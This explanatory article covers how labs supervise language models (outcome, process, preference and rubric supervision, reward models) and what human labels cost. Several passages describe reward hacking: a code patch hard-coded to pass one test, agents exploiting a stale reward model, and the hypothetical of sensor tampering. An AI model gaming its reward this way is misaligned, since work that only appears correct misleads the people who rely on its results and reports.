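# How the Cost of Human Labels Shapes the Way AI Labs Supervise Their Models

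## What are labs choosing between when they decide how to supervise a model?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from examples. Its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. This stage, called pretraining, doesn't require anyone to judge the model's predictions, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text. The resulting model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a webpage is a different task from following instructions helpfully and safely.

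Labs close that gap with further training, called post-training, which requires judgments of quality. A label is one recorded judgment, such as "correct", "step 4 is wrong", or "A is better than B". Labs pay people called annotators to produce labels. Labs can use labels in training in several ways, which differ in how much human work they take and how much of the model's work anyone looks at.

### From demonstrations to scores

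To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired 40 contractors. The contractors began by writing demonstrations, which are the responses they would want to see to given prompts. Training on demonstrations is still next-token prediction, but on a small, carefully chosen set of texts. It gives the model good examples to imitate but no information about which of its own outputs are bad, and somebody has to write every example in full.

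Reinforcement learning comes next and works by trial and error. The model receives a prompt and writes one complete attempt, called a rollout, which is given a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the model tries again. A common version, GRPO, samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. For example, rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become +1, +1, −1 and −1 after standardizing. If all four rewards are the same, the model learns nothing from that group.

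Every rollout needs a score, and each one is new text that nobody has judged. The volumes are large even in academic work. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the work of grading 96,000 rollouts on medical questions. With nearly twelve criteria to check per response, the grading requires more than a million verdicts, which a small open-weight model could deliver in about 14 hours on one GPU. People would be too slow for a training run, so every scheme in use produces scores without a person reading each rollout.

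### A word problem and a bug report

Two tasks illustrate the differences. One is a word problem from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a study at Google's lab DeepMind. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The answer is 12. One of the study's models reached it by correctly calculating that Tyrion uses six masks a day, then stating that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplying six by two.

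The coding request comes from *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026). An agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, has to resolve an issue filed against a code repository. The issue might be that a program crashes when it opens an empty file.

The simplest scheme, outcome supervision, scores only the result. Someone writes an answer key once, which may be just "12" or a set of tests that a working repair should pass. A program then compares each final answer with the key, or runs the tests on each patch, and returns a score called a verifiable reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes rules that check the accuracy of answers, a compiler that runs competition code against predefined test cases, and an equally weighted reward for formatting. For coding agents, labs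 package the tasks, tools and automatic grader into a reinforcement-learning environment, a simulated workspace in which the model can practice.

The main attraction of checking only the final answer is that the human work does not grow with the number of rollouts. But this method gives Tyrion's solution full marks. Uesato and colleagues use "trace error" for the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. An answer key cannot detect any of those wrong steps. The coding equivalent is a patch that returns a canned value for the one empty file in the test but does not handle empty files in general. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

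Process supervision trains on judgments of the steps. An annotator reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, and says where it goes wrong. In the DeepMind study, annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. Steps before the mark counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. On the mask problem, they would mark the sentence about two days in a day. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), had annotators label each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. For the bug report, the steps are actions: the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the lines it changed. Only a programmer who follows the session can judge them.

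In this case, the lab stores a set of solutions with a verdict on each step. It can reuse an answer key on the next rollout, but not these verdicts, because the steps will be different. Lightman and colleagues could check final answers automatically throughout their dataset, but found "no simple way to automate process supervision", so they hired people to judge the steps.

Much of what users want, such as an explanation of the mask problem that would help a ten-year-old, has neither an answer key nor a clear sequence of steps. For such cases labs use preference comparisons, in which an annotator reads two whole responses and says which is better, and the lab stores the pair and the winner. Given the faulty solution and a clean one, a careful annotator picks the clean one, but an annotator in a hurry sees that both answers are 12 and may choose on style. For the bug report, the annotator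 might compare a three-line repair with one that rewrites half the module, both of which pass the tests. The label records which response won, but not why or where the other went wrong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually means training on labels of this kind.

With a rubric, a person does the work before grading starts. An expert writes a list of weighted criteria for a task, and the lab stores it. A grader, nowadays usually another model, then decides which criteria each response meets. Plesner and colleagues calculate the score by adding up the weights of all the criteria met, including negative weights for faults, and dividing by the total of the positive weights. An invented rubric for the mask problem could award 5 points for the answer 12, 3 for showing six masks a day and 2 for explaining the doubling correctly, and subtract 4 for any false statement. The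 faulty solution would then score (5 + 3 − 4) / 10 = 0.4 and a clean one would score 1, whereas the answer check would have given both 1. For the patch, the criteria might include handling empty files and adding a test, with a deduction for changing unrelated code. People can still take part in the grading. In *APTER* (2026), a training method built on expert rubrics, human annotations can replace or calibrate the judge model's scores where they exist.

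In AI feedback, a model produces the label instead of a person. The model can replace an annotator in any of these schemes, for example by picking the better of two patches or marking the bad step in Tyrion's arithmetic. People write the instructions, the lab stores them with the model's verdicts, and further verdicts take only computing time. An early example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model evaluates outputs against written principles. Tayal and colleagues describe later work that replaced human annotators with AI judges for preference comparisons, which made the labels much easier to collect in bulk. They also warn that a model that judges its own output can amplify its own biases.

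Labs can use more than one supervision scheme for the same model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes how DeepSeek-R1 was trained. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks used only rule-based rewards. A later round kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning and added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, which rules could not adequately assess.

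### How a reward model stretches a set of labels

Training produces many more outputs than step labels and preference comparisons cover. Labs score the rest with a reward model, which is trained on the labels to predict the judgment a person would give. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number instead of text.

For preference comparisons the standard recipe, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full, goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. The reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B). The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

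P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of beating the other, and a response that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. Training minimizes −log P(chosen beats rejected), averaged over the labeled pairs. This loss is close to zero when the model scores the annotator's choice well above the other response, and large when it has the order backward. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

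An outcome reward model learns from whole solutions marked right or wrong, and a process reward model learns from marks on individual steps. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step predictions to get one score for the whole solution, the estimated probability that every step is correct. If a process reward model gave the first step of the mask solution 0.97 and the second 0.10, the solution would score just under 0.10. The labels used to train an outcome reward model would count the same solution as correct.

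A trained reward model can score any number of rollouts, and reward models were meant to save human effort from early on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots using human feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. They presented this as a way to reduce the cost of human oversight to a practical level. InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage used training prompts with no human labels.

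A reward model reduces the need for human labels, but it only predicts what people would say, and training pushes the main model toward whatever outputs the reward model overrates. The labels also go out of date, because the main model's outputs drift away from the ones people judged as it changes, and the lab has to collect more. The chapter on preference data in the Manning edition of Lambert's book lists two main difficulties: the cost and complexity of collection, and the need for labels on outputs of the model currently in training.

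### What limits the supply of labels

A lab's label budget is the money, expert hours and calendar time it has for human labels on a project. How far the budget goes depends on the price per label, annotator expertise, and throughput, which is the number of labels of acceptable quality that people can produce per hour or week. Expertise matters because many judgments are worthless from someone who does not understand the task.

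These constraints affect some schemes more than others. An answer key requires expertise only when someone writes it, and after that throughput hardly matters, whereas step labels require expertise for every solution. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where programs can measure the power consumption and area of a finished layout, but judging the moves that led to it takes detailed expert knowledge. The same constraints affect research on supervision. The DeepMind study used a single dataset of grade-school problems because recruiting annotators who could evaluate the reasoning carried a large up-front cost. Lightman and colleagues could not afford to repeat their main comparisons with human labels, so they used their largest process reward model as a substitute annotator.

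### The case for supervising process

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (April 2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, which built the AI research assistant Elicit, argue that developers should supervise how a system works and not only what it achieves. They place systems on a spectrum, from those made of steps that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning, to those optimized end to end on their final results. They want developers to break long tasks into short ones that make sense by themselves, which is a broader idea than labeling lines of arithmetic. They give the James Webb Space Telescope as an analogy. Engineers had no earlier results to go on, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

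Their first reason was that data on outcomes for long-range forecasting or policy is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" to gather, so supervising process may be the only option. In the mask problem, by contrast, the outcome is nearly free to check, so cost favors supervising outcomes. Their second reason was safety. Any measurable outcome is a stand-in for what people want, and a capable enough system trained on the stand-in will eventually raise its score by illegitimate means, such as tampering with sensors. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) made a related claim, that step labels directly train a model to produce reasoning that people endorse.

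Vendrov, commenting on the post, doubted that process-based systems stay easier to understand as they grow. He thought that if a developer says what outcome a system was optimized for and in what environment, its failures might be easier to predict than those of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. On that view, limited human supervision may do more good if it goes toward specifying the outcome better. Uesato and colleagues took a position in between, that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success and process feedback suits the rest.

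The cost of labels is an obvious possible reason for labs to move away from supervising process, but there are others. Ought thought that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting process feedback, and a research taste that favored outcomes even where they worked worse. DeepSeek said it kept learned reward models, both outcome and process, out of its reasoning training because of reward hacking. If cost is the deciding factor, we would expect labs to return to checking steps once step labels become cheap, and until then to rely on checking answers even for tasks where a correct result is poor evidence of sound work. Cheaper labels would change much less if the deciding factor is infrastructure, taste or reward hacking.

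## What does a human judgment cost, and how much do labs spend on them?

The cost of a label depends mainly on who gives it and how long it takes them. Hourly pay alone varies more than thirtyfold. At the low end, in *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid annotators in China $12 an hour to find the first wrong step in solutions to science and logic problems. The annotators had bachelor's degrees, in the matching subject for the science problems, and had to pass a competency test first. Surge AI, one of the largest American vendors of labels, paid around $30 an hour on its general annotation platform, according to *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 magazine feature.

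Specialists earn far more. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $120 an hour for software engineers, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $400 for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. Typical pay may be lower, since these are advertised rates and some are ceilings. Still, top rates seem to have risen. In 2025 Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and grade AI models, was paying up to $200 an hour, its co-founder Brendan Foody said in TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*.

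### From an hourly rate to the price of a label

The cost of a usable label is the hourly rate multiplied by the time per judgment and the number of annotators who judge each item, divided by the share of items that pass quality checks.

Sun and colleagues found in a pilot that annotators needed about 10 minutes per solution, so they paid each annotator $2 per solution. Three annotators judged every solution. The team discarded about 15% of solutions because the annotators either reached no majority or found no error in a solution whose final answer was wrong. Each usable solution therefore cost about $2 × 3 / 0.85 = $7.06. The 3,595 solutions in the finished dataset cost roughly $25,000 and took 2,100 hours of work, not counting the quality inspectors or the time annotators spent settling disagreements.

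A lab that hires contractors through a vendor also pays the vendor's share. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. At that ratio, every dollar a contractor receives costs the lab about $1.50.

The table below applies the same arithmetic to the other hourly rates. It assumes, unrealistically, that everyone needs ten minutes.

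| Annotator | Hourly rate | One judgment | Usable item (three judgments, 15% discarded) | The same item through a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate in China | $12 | $2 | $7 | $11 |
| General annotator at Surge | $30 | $5 | $18 | $26 |
| Software engineer | $120 | $20 | $71 | $106 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | $28 | $100 | $150 |
| Civil rights attorney | $400 | $67 | $235 | $353 |

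Much professional work takes longer to judge than a textbook problem. If an attorney needs an hour to check a contract, the price in the last column rises from about $350 to about $2,100. Labs can save money by using one annotator per item instead of three, but then nobody catches that annotator's mistakes.

### The price of a task

Labs now buy much of their expertise as reinforcement-learning tasks, each with its own grader. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered prices from 18 people at labs and at startups that build the tasks. Several put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. An exclusive deal, in which the vendor promises not to sell the same tasks to other labs, costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

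Many tasks also need a simulated product for the model to work in. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned figures around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the workplace chat program Slack. One copy can support hundreds of tasks, so a $300,000 copy adds about $1,000 per task if a lab builds 300 tasks on it. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of the $20,000 website copies. Labs buy each copy once and reuse it for later models.

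Prices in China look similar. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data industry, cites offers of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions in an application. A workplace record that includes the full sequence of operations can sell for around 10,000 yuan ($1,500).

A task usually costs a lab much less than the compute it then spends on it. Mechanize, a startup that builds software engineering tasks, estimates that labs use about $2,400 of compute per task during reinforcement learning. A broken $500 task therefore wastes $2,900, more than four-fifths of it compute. So even a lab trying to save money has a reason to pay for careful human work. Suppose a second expert charges $400 to attempt each task without seeing the solution. The check pays for itself if it exposes a broken task at least one time in six, because each catch saves $2,400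 of compute.

Unlike website copies, tasks become less useful as a lab's model improves. One person told Barber and Denain that a lab might discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. The lab then has to buy harder tasks, which usually take more hours from better experts.

### How much labs spend in total

Labs rarely publish their label budgets, so the best evidence comes from the companies that sell to them. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports, from the company's financial documents, that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic train. If contractors received two-thirds of the $614 million, they earned about $410 million, or $2.3 million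 a day. If they averaged $100 an hour, which is a guess, they worked about four million hours in six months, equivalent to some 4,000 people working full time.

Some figures for Mercor are larger. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reported that the company said it had reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue. Sacra, a private-company research firm, estimates that annualized revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October 2026. Annualized figures project a recent month's revenue over a full year, so for a company growing this fast they are well above what customers have actually paid.

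In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue puts annual spending across all vendors at roughly $7 billion but does not explain how he reached the figure. It is at least consistent with the $2 billion annualized revenue he mentions for Mercor, which would be a bit more than a quarter of the total. *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), a white paper from the American policy group ARI, says that the leading labs each spend roughly $1 billion a year on annotation. That number comes from a June 2025 Time magazine article by Perrigo and is now well over a year old.

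Chinese labs also buy from American vendors. The six largest reportedly spend about $500 million a year with them on data-labeling services of every kind. This widely repeated estimate comes from an August 2026 Forbes report, and it is third-hand. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* explains that two data-labeling entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure and said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. At one vendor, Mercor, Chinese labs account for about 2% of second-quarter revenue, or at most $12 million, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. Another vendor, AfterQuery, gets at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers.

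Vendor revenue is an imperfect measure of what labs spend on human judgments. It includes software environments and recruiting as well as labels, and it omits the salaries of people who work for a lab directly. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building an in-house data team, partly to avoid vendors' margins, and that xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" since it launched. In China, people familiar with DeepSeek told 硅星人Pro that nine in ten of the company's researchers do data-related work, and that labs sometimes assign research groups to labeling while they wait for chips.

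### Do labels cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that labels now cost more than compute and will become the bottleneck for AI progress if the trend continues. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of major labeling companies with the compute costs of leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B. By this estimate, labeling cost about 3.1 times as much as compute.

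Zhu and Kang's footnotes narrow the claim considerably. The compute figure covers only the final training run of each model, not the research that preceded it or the cost of building data centers. On their numbers, if a lab's experiments and other research runs cost more than 2.1 times its final runs, its total compute bill exceeds its labeling bill. The comparison is also uneven, because a vendor's revenue includes the year's sales to every customer for every project, whereas the compute figure covers one run each for a handful of models. Leaving out in-house annotation has the opposite effect, because it understates what labels cost. The revenue estimates are also uncertain. Zhu and Kang cite a Bloomberg figure of about $870 million for Scale AI's 2024 revenue, whereas Kourabi and Patel put it above $1.4 billion.

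Zhu and Kang also look at two models whose developers disclosed their training costs. Reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 training samples. At $100 per sample, human labels would have cost $14 million, or 28 times the compute. SkyRL-SQL, which turns questions into database queries, took $360 of compute and 600 annotated examples, which would cost $60,000 at the same price. The table above suggests that $100 is reasonable for an item that three physicists have checked. But the price is Zhu and Kang's assumption, and MiniMax did not report what it spent on labels. Labs can often get tasks far more cheaply. For example, Kourabi and Patel note that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. Buying that many at $200 each would have cost almost $5 million.

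In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate that paying people to write the training datasets of 64 language models from scratch would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. Their argument is about what developers owe the writers of existing text, and it has little to do with what developers pay annotators.

Barber and Denain compare spending on environments with the whole research effort, where compute is the larger expense. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments over the following year. OpenAI is projected to spend around $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. The two companies differ in size, but the second figure is nearly twenty times the first. Even if OpenAI were every data vendor's only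 customer, willdepue's $7 billion would be little more than a third of its spending on research compute.

Both comparisons can be right. Labels may well cost more than a model's last training run, especially if the model is small, but they almost certainly cost less than all the compute a leading lab uses to develop it.

### Would less spending on labels slow progress?

A cheap input can still be essential, so the share of spending that goes to labels doesn't show whether they limit AI progress. A better test is how much progress would slow if labs bought fewer. One skeptical estimate is that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on experts who label or make individual data points.

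The case for this estimate rests partly on labs spending much more on researchers and experiments than on labels. It also distinguishes paying people to make data from research into better ways of making it, such as improved methods for filtering web text, which a researcher can develop without understanding the individual documents. AI models can do much of the work of building environments. Most labeling requires decent general judgment, and a model can apply what it learns in one field to another. On this view, Anthropic's models have become good at mathematics and cybersecurity even though the company does not appear to have hired many mathematicians and security experts as annotators.

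willdepue uses the same two fields to argue the opposite. He thinks that OpenAI pulled ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in cybersecurity because each had dedicated teams collecting data and building custom tasks for that field. He calls data coverage the binding constraint on automating the economy and expects spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030. He also argues that the last few percent of a job can justify very expensive data, because a system that does 99% of the job still needs a person and one that does all of it does not.

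The disagreement is hard to settle from outside, because labs do not publish how much of their mathematics or security data came from paid experts, and a dedicated team could have generated most of its tasks with a model. The published prices give some support to willdepue, since labs are unlikely to pay a physicist $170 an hour, plus a vendor's margin, for judgments that a general annotator or their own model could supply. The prices give less support to his claim about the economy as a whole, because it would be rational for labs to buy expert labels that slightly improved a model in a valuable field, even if that field mattered little to overall progress.

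Labels also matter more under the skeptical estimate than they first appear to. If each leading lab spends about $1 billion a year on them, a cap of $100 million would cut that by nine-tenths. With a 25% slowdown, the upper limit of the estimate, twelve months of progress would take sixteen. A lab with $19 billion of compute would pay $900 million to avoid a slowdown even close to that.

### How a small expense can hold up one team

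A team cannot always get the labels its company could afford. Lightman and colleagues ran into this limit even at OpenAI, one of the richest labs in the world. For a university group, the imbalance between labeling and compute costs can be extreme, as the $360 of compute for SkyRL-SQL suggests.

A large company can afford the training data for a whole professional field. A model training team told 硅星人Pro that 10,000 to 100,000 good items can make a model quite strong in some specialized fields. At 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, those items would cost between $1.5 million and $44 million. The top of that range is about 0.2% of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute.

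For a big lab, getting expert work done quickly is harder than paying for it. Suppose a team wants 10,000 legal tasks, each needing three hours of attorneys' time to write, solve and check. The 30,000 hours would cost $12 million at $400 an hour, or $18 million through a vendor, and a big lab could easily afford either. But if the vendor has 100 suitable attorneys who each work ten hours a week alongside their practice, the job takes 30 weeks. Finishing in six weeks would take 500 attorneys, and someone would have to recruit, train and check the other 400. In the meantime, the lab's model may improve enough to make some of the early tasks useless.

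Labeling output grows more slowly than the budget because experts are hard to manage and, by some accounts, hard to find. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, and that the main bottleneck is managing them and controlling quality. But Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor, told 硅星人Pro that finding them has become hard too. Being good at Python is no longer enough to qualify an engineer for some projects, because Mercor also needs to see how that person connects different tools inside a customer-management system.

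More compute doesn't speed up the attorneys. A lab can use it right away on mathematics and coding, which have plenty of automatically graded tasks, and its models will keep improving there while the legal team waits. willdepue thinks this has already happened, and that models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if labs had equally broad training data for them.

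## How many human judgments does each method need?

The number of judgments varies even more between methods than hourly pay does between annotators. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, give a simple way to count them. Suppose a lab has N problems, its model writes n solutions to each, and a solution has m steps on average.

| Method | Human judgments | Example: 1,000 problems, 100 solutions each, 10 steps per solution |
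|---|---|---|
| A person writes an answer key and a program does the grading | N | 1,000 |
| A person grades every final result | N × n | 100,000 |
| A person grades every step | N × n × m | 1,000,000 |

Rubrics count like answer keys here, with one per problem however many solutions the model writes.

Yu and colleagues applied this to GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. They had 7,473 training problems, 100 solutions to each, and about 4.5 steps per solution. The answer key takes 7,473 judgments. Labeling the steps takes 2,619,923, about 350 times as many, even though this count excludes the last step of each solution, which can be checked against the answer key.

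Their other task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. A puzzle can have several solutions, so they counted one judgment for each of the 90,000 attempts, compared with 360,914 for the steps. Without a stored answer, process supervision needs only four times as many judgments as outcome supervision, because an attempt has four steps on average. Nobody paid people to make these millions of judgments. A program checked the Game of 24 and GPT-4 labeled the steps in GSM8K, so the counts show how many judgments people would have had to make.

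They also don't show how many labels each method needs to produce an equally good model. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that outcome supervision may need a much larger dataset.

### Counting comparisons

For preference data, the number of comparisons depends on how many responses an annotator sees at once. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues showed InstructGPT's annotators four to nine responses per prompt to speed up collection, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. Their 33,000 prompts would therefore have given roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

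A lab learns less from a ranking than the number of pairs suggests. If A beats B and B beats C, placing A above C adds no information. A full ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs but carries at most log₂(9!) ≈ 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 independent comparisons could carry. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs and treated them as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from a prompt together.

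Showing several responses still saves time, because much of the work is reading. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) timed annotators at OpenAI who were helping train a model to summarize novels. They estimated that annotators took 2.5 minutes to read a short passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to choose between two summaries. A written demonstration therefore took 6.5 minutes, while a comparison took about 1.8 minutes when annotators made three per passage. Comparisons were about as useful as demonstrations at first, but after the first 5,000 to 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons improved the model more for the same human time.

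### Why step labels can cost the same as outcome labels

Counting labels can be misleading because it ignores how long each one takes. Someone who grades a long solution without an answer key gives only one label but has to read the steps.

Lightman and colleagues make this point in explaining why their annotators stopped at the first wrong step. Without an easily checked answer, deciding whether a solution is correct means looking for its first mistake. An annotator who finds one has done the same reading whether they record "wrong" or "wrong at step 4". If they find no mistake, marking the solution correct also marks every step correct.

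Suppose a solution has ten steps and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. An annotator who stops at the first mistake reads (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/0.1 ≈ 6.5 steps on average, whether labeling the process or the outcome. With an answer key, outcome labels don't require anyone to read the steps. Process supervision therefore needs more human labeling largely because of the answer key, and the difference mostly disappears on tasks without one. Lightman and colleagues expected easily checked answers to be less common in more complex domains than in the competition mathematics they studied.

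If a problem has a short answer that nobody has written down, an annotator can solve it once to create an answer key and compare all n solutions with it, so the count falls back to N. The argument therefore applies best to work with no short answer to match, such as a proof or a piece of legal advice. *DeepSeek-R1* excludes proofs from its mathematics problems because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

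It also assumes that annotators can stop at the first mistake, but reasoning models often correct themselves. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of the model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone, words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent during training. An annotator who finds an error has to keep reading to see whether the model fixes it. If the result can be judged separately, for instance by trying out a repaired program, grading it may be much quicker than following the reasoning.

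An answer key can also reduce the number of step labels a lab needs. Lightman and colleagues used theirs to find solutions with wrong answers, then sent annotators those that their current process reward model rated highest, since each contained at least one mistake the model had missed. In a smaller experiment with a model in place of the annotators, they estimated that choosing solutions this way was 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random. A lab needs an answer key to use this method.

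At first, the team had annotators judge several alternatives for each step. Annotators spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions, so the team switched to showing them complete solutions and ended each task at the first wrong step. The team collected almost 1.1 million step labels. After removing quality checks and steps that annotators could not judge, it kept about 800,000, or just under 11 for each of 75,000 solutions.

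### Grading DeepSeek-R1-Zero by hand

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than a dataset of this kind. DeepSeek published enough detail about R1-Zero to estimate roughly what grading the whole run by hand would take. Training consisted of 10,400 updates to the model, each using 512 outputs (16 attempts at each of 32 questions). That makes 5,324,800 outputs in about 198 hours, or seven to eight every second.

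Suppose one annotator grades each output in one minute for $30 an hour, the rate for general annotators at Surge. Suppose also that the lab discards no labels and pays nothing for recruitment, training, breaks or a vendor's margin. The grading would take about 89,000 hours and cost $2.7 million. To keep up with the model, about 450 people would have to be grading at all times for just over eight days. With eight-hour shifts and no days off, the lab would need about 1,350 people. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the run at $202,000, assuming a GPU rents for $2 an hour, so the labels would have cost 13 times as much as the compute.

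For step labels, suppose that each output has ten steps and each step takes a minute to label. That makes ten minutes per output, the same time Sun and colleagues' annotators needed per solution. The labeling cost then rises to $27 million, more than 130 times the cost of the compute.

The number of questions in the answer key is less certain. DeepSeek describes the run as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions, but it lists only about 80,000 reasoning problems in its training data. The table uses both figures and assumes that a person needs ten minutes to write each answer. The actual time was probably much lower, because many of the questions came from exams and competitions, which usually have published answers.

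| Method | Time assumed | Total hours | People grading at any moment | Cost at $30 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 10 minutes per question, once | 13,000–35,000 | 0 | $0.4–1.0 million |
| Annotators grade final results | 1 minute per output | 89,000 | 450 | $2.7 million |
| Annotators grade steps | 10 minutes per output | 887,000 | 4,500 | $27 million |

One minute per output is enough to compare a final answer with a reference, but not to read the reasoning. In a dataset that DeepSeek later built with a related model, mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, an annotator would need 19 minutes just to read one. If every R1-Zero output were that long and there were no answer key, grading either the results or the steps would cost about $51 million. Outputs were shorter early in the run, so this figure is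 probably too high for reading time alone. But $30 an hour is low for someone who can follow olympiad mathematics. At the $120 an hour advertised for software engineers, every figure in the last column would be four times as large.

Hiring fewer annotators would not reduce the cost of labels, and it would make the run take longer. If 100 annotators worked at any one time and spent a minute on each output, the run would take 37 days instead of eight. It used 512 GPUs, which together cost $1,024 an hour. If the GPUs sat idle while waiting for labels, the delay would add about $700,000, more than three times the original computing cost.

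### How a reward model removes most of the work

A lab can avoid most of this work by having people judge a small sample and using a reward model to score the rest. The Atari and robot experiments by Christiano and colleagues show roughly how small the sample can be.

In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one in three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots learned almost as well as they did from the true score. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, although the researchers had no formula for scoring a backflip.

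"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that using a reward model cut the human feedback needed by a factor of about 1,000. Labeling 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of compute cost $25. The paper concludes that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit, at least when annotators need no expertise.

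InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings for 33,000 prompts and then scored responses to another 31,000. With a reward model, the number of human judgments needed depends on how hard the annotators' preferences are to learn, and no longer directly on how many solutions the main model writes or how long they are. If 33,000 rankings had been enough for a run the size of R1-Zero's, people would have done one ranking for every 160 outputs.

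Reward models were also fairly good substitutes for human judges, at least on responses similar to the ones people had ranked. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, the models predicted the choices of the annotators they had learned from 72.4% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (72.6%).

### Why labs need fresh labels

A reward model becomes less accurate as the main model's outputs drift during training. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all their labels at the start of training. The reward model learned only part of what mattered, and the agents found odd ways to score well on it. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they repeated the same rally indefinitely.

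The researchers normally asked for comparisons throughout training, but less and less often. Once an agent had practiced for twice as long, they collected labels at about half the rate, so each doubling of practice takes about the same number of labels. Going from 10 million to 20 million frames of a game takes about as many as going from 20 million to 40 million. The amount of human work therefore grows slowly as training gets longer.

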